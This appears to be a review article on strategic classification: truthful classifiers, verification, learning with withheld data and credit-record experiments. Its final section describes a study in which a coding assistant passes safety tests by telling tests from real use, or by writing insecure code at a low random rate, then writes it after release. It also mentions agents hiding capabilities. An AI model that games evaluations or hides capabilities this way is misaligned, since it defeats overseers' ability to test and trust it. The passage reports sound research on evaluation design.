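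The algorithm finds only the best *truthful* classifier. Without transitivity, finding the best policy of any kind is NP-hard, because it can require solving this problem. Each deserving type can obtain either certificate in a pair, and each undeserving type can obtain some certificates from different pairs. The principal has to accept one certificate from each pair while letting in as few undeserving types as possible. She can't choose from each pair separately, because an undeserving type gets in if she accepts any of its certificates.

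Zhang and colleagues prove that when agents' preferences differ, finding the best deterministic truthful rule is NP-hard, even if reporting is transitive and there are only three outcomes. The problem remains NP-hard if the outcomes lie on a line and each type likes them less the further they are from its favourite. The infinite edges depend on agents agreeing about which outcomes are better. Without that agreement, a principal willing to use lotteries can still find the best truthful rule efficiently by linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints.

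### When a lottery helps

Randomising can also help when agents value the outcomes the same way. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two types, each able to imitate the other, and three outcomes worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent. The principal must give type 1 the middle outcome and type 2 either of the others. She can't do this without randomising, because the type with the worse outcome would imitate the other. But she can give type 1 the middle outcome and toss a coin to decide whether type 2 gets the best or the worst. Both types then have an expected value of 2, so neither gains by imitating the other.

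A lottery can't help if the principal's cost is convex in the agent's utility, meaning that a mixture of two outcomes never has a lower cost for her than a sure outcome the agent values equally. This condition always holds when there are only two outcomes, so a lottery can't help the college in the earlier example. The condition fails in the coin example because, for type 2, the middle outcome is unacceptable and both extremes have zero cost.

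In such cases, Zhang and colleagues replace each outcome's cost with the lowest expected cost of any lottery that gives the agent the same expected utility. The new costs form the *convex envelope* of the original ones. For type 2, the middle outcome now has a cost of zero, because it stands for the coin toss. The minimum-cut algorithm then finds the best rule for the new costs, and the principal replaces each outcome with the lottery it stands for. No type needs a lottery over more than two outcomes.

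To use a lottery, the principal must know how much more agents prefer one outcome to another, whereas a deterministic rule depends only on how they rank the outcomes. She may also find a lottery hard to defend. Zhang and colleagues themselves say it is difficult to imagine a college openly randomising its admissions.

### Running time

With n types and m outcomes, the graph has about mn points and up to mn² edges. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best minimum-cut algorithm in 2021 took on the order of n^2.5 m^1.5 steps on such a graph, compared with n^2.37 m^2.37 + n^4.74 for linear programming. For 1,000 types and four outcomes, these formulas give about 250 million steps for minimum cuts and 170 trillion for linear programming. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the work grows but don't predict running times. Zhang and colleagues warn that both kinds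 of algorithm keep improving.

Minimum cuts have since become much faster to compute. The capacity of the minimum cut equals the maximum flow that the edges can carry from source to sink. In *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022) showed how to find this flow in time almost proportional to the number of edges. That lowers the figure for 1,000 types from 250 million to about 4 million. No algorithm can do much better on the same graph, since it has to read the edges. In *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs*, Bernstein, Blikstad and colleagues (2025) give a simpler method, implemented in C++, that takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of points. This is nearly as good when there are few outcomes and many possible misreports.

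The remaining obstacle is the number of types. Ten yes-or-no features, any of which may be missing, give 59,049 types, and twenty give 3.5 billion. With that many types, a principal also has too few past cases to estimate a cost for each one, so MINCUT does poorly on real credit records with many features.

Zhang and colleagues extend the algorithm to costs that depend on the whole combination of decisions, provided these costs are *submodular*. With two outcomes, this means that the cost added by accepting a type never rises as the principal accepts more of the other types. A fixed overhead for running a programme meets this condition. They also mention limits on the number of students, but a strict limit violates the condition, because an extra admission costs more once the places are full. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021), by Zhang and Conitzer, gives an efficient algorithm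 for repeated decisions when the number of rounds is fixed.

### Checks that sometimes fail

So far, a false claim has either always succeeded or always failed. But the college might be able to catch only some of the applicants who hide scores. Suppose it accepts the first and third groups and rejects anyone it catches. If it misses a quarter of the second group, it makes 30 errors on average, the same number as with the best truthful rule without checks. If it catches more than three quarters, checking leads to fewer errors, and the 20 qualified applicants with one score get in.

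*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) develops a general theory of such checks. The agent makes a claim, and the principal then chooses a pass-fail test. The probability of passing depends on the agent's type, and any agent can fail on purpose. The best test for each claim may depend on the principal's goal.

Choosing a test is simple if, for each type, one test is *most discerning*. This means that, for any other available test, the principal can convert the results of the most discerning one so that honest agents of that type are as likely to pass as on the other test, and no impostor is more likely to pass. She can then give the most discerning test to everyone who claims the type, whatever her aim. All she needs to know about verification is the probability, α(B|A), that type A passes as type B.

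If honest agents always pass, Ball and Kattwinkel show that a table of such probabilities is consistent with most-discerning tests exactly when

α(C|A) ≥ α(B|A) × α(C|B)

for all types A, B and C. If A passes as B half the time and B passes as C half the time, A must pass as C at least a quarter of the time. When every probability is 0 or 1, the condition is simply transitivity. The three-type chain violates it, since the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

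How well imperfect checks work depends on how severely the principal can punish a liar. If she catches only one liar in ten, a penalty worth more than nine times the value of acceptance will still deter everyone. Ball and Kattwinkel note that with unlimited penalties, weak checks would be almost as good as perfect ones, so they assume that an agent can always leave with a payoff of zero. Under the same assumption, an applicant whom the college would reject for a low score loses nothing by trying to hide it.

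In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study agents who can tell any lie but may be caught and punished. Students report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. Honesty must be each student's best choice, and no honest student may receive a lower grade than he deserves. Within these limits, the teacher wants to retest few students and inflate few grades.

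The best rules have a cutoff. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5. Anyone who reports 0.5 or less gets 0.5 without a retest. Someone who reports 0.8 gets 0.8, but the teacher retests him with probability 37.5% and gives him 0 if he lied. A liar who reports 0.8 therefore expects to get 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which he could have had without lying. If the teacher can give liars −1 instead of 0, she needs to retest only 16.7% of those who report 0.8.

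Meir and colleagues prove that no rule that meets the teacher's conditions offers a better trade-off between retests and inflated grades. They calculate from the 2022 distribution of SAT scores that retesting 20% of students would keep the average inflation below 5% of the grade, even if no grade could fall below 0. But if some students deserve 0 and the teacher can't give less, she has to retest everyone to avoid inflation altogether.

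Retests are also noisy, so an honest student may do worse the second time. Meir and colleagues then promise honest students only that they will, on average, get at least what they deserve. Their rules here rely on negative grades. They conjecture that if grades can't go below 0, the teacher can do no better than a mixture of retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

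## Training a classifier on past data and testing it against withholding

A principal can compute the best classifier with a minimum cut only if she knows how many qualified and unqualified agents there are of each type. In practice she has a limited number of past cases, and a rule that fits them well may do badly on new agents. In *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, Zhang and Conitzer work out how many past cases she needs when the new agents will also react to the rule.

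The standard method of learning from examples is *empirical risk minimisation*. The principal picks, from a set of candidate rules called the *hypothesis class*, the rule that makes the fewest errors on the past cases. If the class is very rich, some rule in it will fit those cases by luck, which is called overfitting. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this richness. It is the size of the largest set of types that rules in the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Minimum-balance rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts the poorer of two customers and rejects the richer.

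Suppose the principal wants to be at least 1 − δ certain of finding a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class. If the VC dimension is d, the number of past cases she needs is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of cases.

### Training that anticipates misreporting

Ordinary training can fail on the three-type chain, in which each type can imitate only the next. Zhang and Conitzer suppose that half of all agents are unqualified and of type 1, half are qualified and of type 2, and nobody is of type 3. Ordinary training finds a rule that rejects 1 and accepts 2, with no errors on the past cases. Once the principal announces this rule, every type 1 agent reports 2, and the rule is wrong half the time. Accepting only reports of 3 would make no errors, because type 2 agents can report 3 and type 1 agents cannot. More data would not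 help the principal find this second rule, because none of the past cases is of type 3.

The fix is to score each past case by the best decision the agent could have obtained. If an agent of type x deserved the decision y (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), a policy f is wrong about him when the largest f(x′) among the reports x′ available to him differs from y. By this measure, the rule that accepts 2 already has a 50% error rate in training, and the rule that accepts only 3 makes no errors. The formula for the number of cases still holds, except that d is now the VC dimension of the *effective hypothesis class*, which consists of the effective classifiers of all the candidate rules. Zhang and Conitzer prove that no method can learn from fewer cases, up to a constant factor.

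Misreporting can make this dimension much smaller. In the bank example, if the principal considers every possible set of statements, the class has infinite VC dimension. But each set works as a minimum balance, so the effective class has dimension 1.

It can also make the dimension much larger. Suppose there are ten types and 1,024 certificates, one for each subset of the types. Only the types in a subset can obtain its certificate. The principal considers only rules that accept one certificate and no other report. This class has dimension 1, since no rule in it accepts two different reports. But by choosing the certificate she can admit any subset of the ten types, so the effective class has dimension 10. Similar constructions make the dimension infinite, in which case no number of past cases is enough.

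Cohen, Mansour and colleagues show in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) that this can happen only if agents have unlimited options. If no agent has more than k false reports available, misreporting multiplies the dimension by at most about log k. In the certificate example, each type can obtain 512 certificates, and the base-2 logarithm of 512 is 9, so the jump from 1 to 10 is about the largest possible.

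An agent who can change a number by any small amount has infinitely many false reports, so the bound no longer applies. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, construct a class of dimension 1 on the number line that becomes unlearnable when everyone can move up to a fixed distance. In a simplified version, each subset of the whole numbers from 1 to n has one rule, which accepts a single point slightly above each number in the subset. The gap, which serves the same purpose as the certificates, is different for every rule, so no two rules accept the same point. But an agent at 4⅓ who can move by up to a third can reach the accepted point above 4 if there is one, whatever the gap. The rules can therefore divide the agents at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

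No lender would use such rules. Filmus and colleagues prove that a learnable class of rules stays learnable when people can misreport, as long as formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms describe both the rules and the possible misreports. The result covers linear rules, decision trees and the usual kinds of neural networks.

### Truthfulness as a guard against overfitting

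Ordinarily, a principal must restrict the hypothesis class to learn anything. If a classifier can treat each type independently, past cases of some types provide no evidence about the others. Zhang and Conitzer found that a principal who requires the classifier to be truthful often needs no other restriction. Truthfulness links each type to those that can imitate it, so past cases of one type are evidence about others.

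The *intrinsic VC dimension* of a reporting structure is the size of the largest set of types in which none can reach another, directly or through a series of imitations. It equals the VC dimension of the class of all truthful classifiers. If A can reach B, no truthful classifier rejects A and accepts B, so truthful classifiers cannot label the two in all four possible ways. If no type in a set can reach another, the principal can admit any part of the set by accepting only that part and the types that can reach a member of it. This classifier is truthful and rejects the rest of the set.

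The intrinsic dimension is 1 for bank balances, because the richer of any two customers can always imitate the poorer. Reporting is also transitive in this case, so the principal loses no accuracy by requiring truthfulness. She can learn a nearly optimal policy from a moderate number of past customers without knowing anything in advance about who will benefit from the product.

But a low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee a good classifier. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, consider types numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., each of which can imitate its neighbours on both sides. Every type can reach every other in steps, so the intrinsic dimension is again 1, but the only truthful classifiers accept everyone or reject everyone. If half the agents are qualified, either classifier misclassifies half of them. If the qualified types are those from 10 upwards,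 a principal who gives up truthfulness can avoid all errors by accepting only reports of 11 or more.

When agents can only withhold data, two different records with the same number of gaps can't imitate each other, so the intrinsic dimension is at least the number of possible records with any given number of gaps. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 complete records and 15,360 with exactly three gaps, so the dimension is at least 15,360. By the formula, leaving out constants, the principal then needs about 1.5 million past cases to get within ten percentage points of the best classifier. If a feature can take any value in a range, the dimension is infinite. Zhang and Conitzer's matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, so with rich records the principal has to restrict the class of classifiers after all.

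### Three classifiers for withheld data

Krishnaswamy and colleagues give three practical, truthful methods in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*. They assume that some data are missing for innocent reasons, because otherwise the principal could reject anyone with a gap in his record.

MINCUT applies the minimum-cut algorithm to the past cases themselves. It accepts a new applicant if he can imitate a past case on the accepted side of the cut, and rejects him otherwise. When there are only a few features, each with a few possible values, most applicants match some past case. With two exact measurements, the chance that a new applicant shares either of them with a past case is zero, so MINCUT rejects every new applicant with a complete record.

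The second method, *hill-climbing*, combines several simpler rules. Each rule uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them. The classifier accepts an applicant if at least one rule does. Hiding a feature can only lead more rules to reject an applicant, so nobody gains by it. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier for withheld data has this form. The principal can fit each rule with any standard method, such as logistic regression or a neural network.

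She trains each rule on the past cases that all the other rules reject, since the remaining cases are accepted whatever it decides. She repeats this until the number of errors stops falling. Every round but the last removes at least one error, so the process always ends, but it may not reach the minimum. In the minimum-cut example, 55 of the 100 college applicants are qualified. Suppose the college has one rule for single scores and another that requires two. If it trains the two-score rule first, that rule accepts the 35 applicants with two high scores. Of the 65 who remain, 25 are qualified and 40 are not, so the single-score rule rejects them all. The result is 30 errors, the minimum. If the college trains the single-score rule first, that rule accepts all 100 applicants, which leaves no cases for training the other rule, and training can stop at 45 errors.

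The number of past cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so in practice the principal has to use a few important features or only small subsets.

The third method modifies *logistic regression*, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and accepts anyone whose total is at least zero. Krishnaswamy and colleagues scale the features so that none is negative, count a missing feature as zero, and require every weight to be zero or more. Hiding a feature then can't raise the total. During training, they reset any weight that turns negative to zero. The intercept must remain free to be negative. (The article's printed pseudocode resets it as well, which would make the classifier accept everyone.)

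A feature that counts against the applicant, such as debt, would get a weight of zero, but the principal can still use it by reversing the scale. If debts run from 0 to 50, an applicant who owes 30 scores 20, and one who hides his debts scores 0, as if he owed the maximum. The principal can also divide the feature into ranges and give each range its own weight, which also works when both very high and very low values are bad signs. Krishnaswamy and colleagues found that this *discretisation* did better in practice.

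### Results on credit records

The experiments, published in 2021, used credit-approval records from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. Krishnaswamy and colleagues balanced the classes, so that random guessing would be right half the time, and removed some values at random to imitate data missing for reasons other than withholding. The results here are averages over 100 runs with 20% of values removed. To simulate withholding, they let each applicant in the test data hide values if doing so would get him accepted.

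They compared their methods with two standard ways of handling gaps. *Imputation* fills each gap with the feature's average or most common value. *Reduced-feature modelling* fits a separate model to each combination of available features. With four features and logistic regression as the underlying method, the accuracies under withholding were as follows, with the accuracy under honest reporting in brackets where it differs:

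| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 79.2% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| MINCUT | 77.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 65.2% |
| Truthful regression | 78.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Imputation | 79.1% (79.6%) | 58.0% (66.3%) | 66.0% (71.4%) | 61.8% (67.0%) |
| Reduced-feature | 54.5% (80.8%) | 50.8% (63.1%) | 51.1% (67.0%) | 59.0% (66.5%) |

Reduced-feature modelling was the most accurate method on the Australian data when everyone was honest, but the least accurate under withholding, because applicants can vary what they withhold until one of its many models accepts them. Hill-climbing was the most consistent method.

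Imputation did as well as hill-climbing on the Australian and Polish data, although it takes no account of incentives. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that the values it filled in happened to count against applicants, who therefore had little reason to withhold data. A lender could check for this before replacing an existing system. Discretising the same four features lowered imputation's accuracy under withholding to 76.2% on the Australian data and 63.1% on the Polish.

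The differences were larger when all the features were used, in discretised form. On the Polish data, which have 64 features, imputation's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 50.3% under withholding, while the truthful regression achieved 77.3%. Across the four datasets, the truthful regression came within 0.4 to 3 percentage points of imputation's accuracy with honest applicants, so robustness reduced accuracy only slightly. MINCUT was close to guessing on all four, with accuracy between 49.9% and 55.0%, because hardly any new applicant matched a past case.

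The simulation puts imputation at a disadvantage because it assumes that every applicant knows the rule and finds the best items to hide. The truthful methods are equally accurate however shrewd the applicants are. Removing values at random is a more serious simplification because it makes the gaps uninformative. Real applicants with no credit history may differ from the rest in ways that matter to a lender.

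### Relaxing the assumptions

Both 2021 papers assume that agents reported honestly in the past cases. Krishnaswamy and colleagues suggested studying a principal whose data consist of agents' responses to an earlier classifier. Cohen and colleagues point out that the principal can get honest data by accepting or rejecting everyone for a while, since agents then gain nothing by misreporting. In their model, she needs no more cases than she would with honest records. But a lender that accepted everyone would lose money on bad loans, and one that rejected everyone wouldn't find out who would have repaid. If every mistake counts from the start, the guarantee is much weaker, because the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k instead of log k.

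The principal may not know the reporting structure either. Lechner and Urner prove that if the structure she assumes is close to the true one, by a measure they define, the classifier she learns will be nearly as good. Their guarantee uses a stricter count of errors, which also includes cases where a rule gives an agent a reason to misreport. In the three-type chain, the rule that accepts only 3 errs on every type 2 agent, who has to exaggerate, and the rule that accepts 2 and 3 errs on every type 1 agent, who gets in. The better rule under this count is the one that affects fewer people, and every class of finite VC dimension is learnable. Most work, including *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), doesn't count it as an error when a qualified agent has to misreport to get in.

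The problem is harder when agents differ in the misreports they can make and the principal never sees what those are. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, note that she then can't score past cases by the best decision each agent could have obtained. If the possible misreports follow no pattern, the number of cases she needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, whereas in ordinary learning it grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 candidate rules, the two factors are 1,000 and about 7. If agents can move only within some distance of their true position, and she sees that position before choosing each rule, roughly logarithmic growth is possible again.

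Agents may also know less than the theory assumes. In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) writes that people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them, and that no standard model of partial knowledge has emerged. Hiding the current classifier from agents doesn't necessarily help the principal. According to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), she can make more mistakes when agents know only her past classifiers, because they respond to rules she no longer uses.

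Finally, in the theory, every change an agent makes counts as a disguise. Podimata contrasts a student who changes schools to improve his class rank with one who studies more and becomes better qualified. Results about disguise don't necessarily carry over to real improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes a proof that a class can be learnable when agents only disguise themselves but unlearnable when they improve.

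### AI systems as the agents

Krishnaswamy and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their work has an AI safety benefit, which concerns the reliability of software that judges people. They argue that a classifier trained without regard to withholding changes what people submit as soon as it is in use, and then performs much worse than it did in training.

Conitzer has since considered tests in which the AI system itself may have a stake in the result. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, including Conitzer, imagine a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 tasks if it never writes insecure code in the tests. A system that wrote insecure code at random 1% of the time would almost certainly fail. One whose goal is to write insecure code after release will pass every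 time if it can tell tests from real tasks. If it can't, and it gains nothing from behaving well, its best plan is to write insecure code about once in every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if released it will write insecure code about ten times.

Kovařík and colleagues don't cite the classification papers, and their model has no reporting structure. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) do apply partial verification to AI agents, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In their model, agents can hide capabilities but can't fake them. Reporting is therefore transitive, as it is for withheld test scores, and a revelation principle holds.
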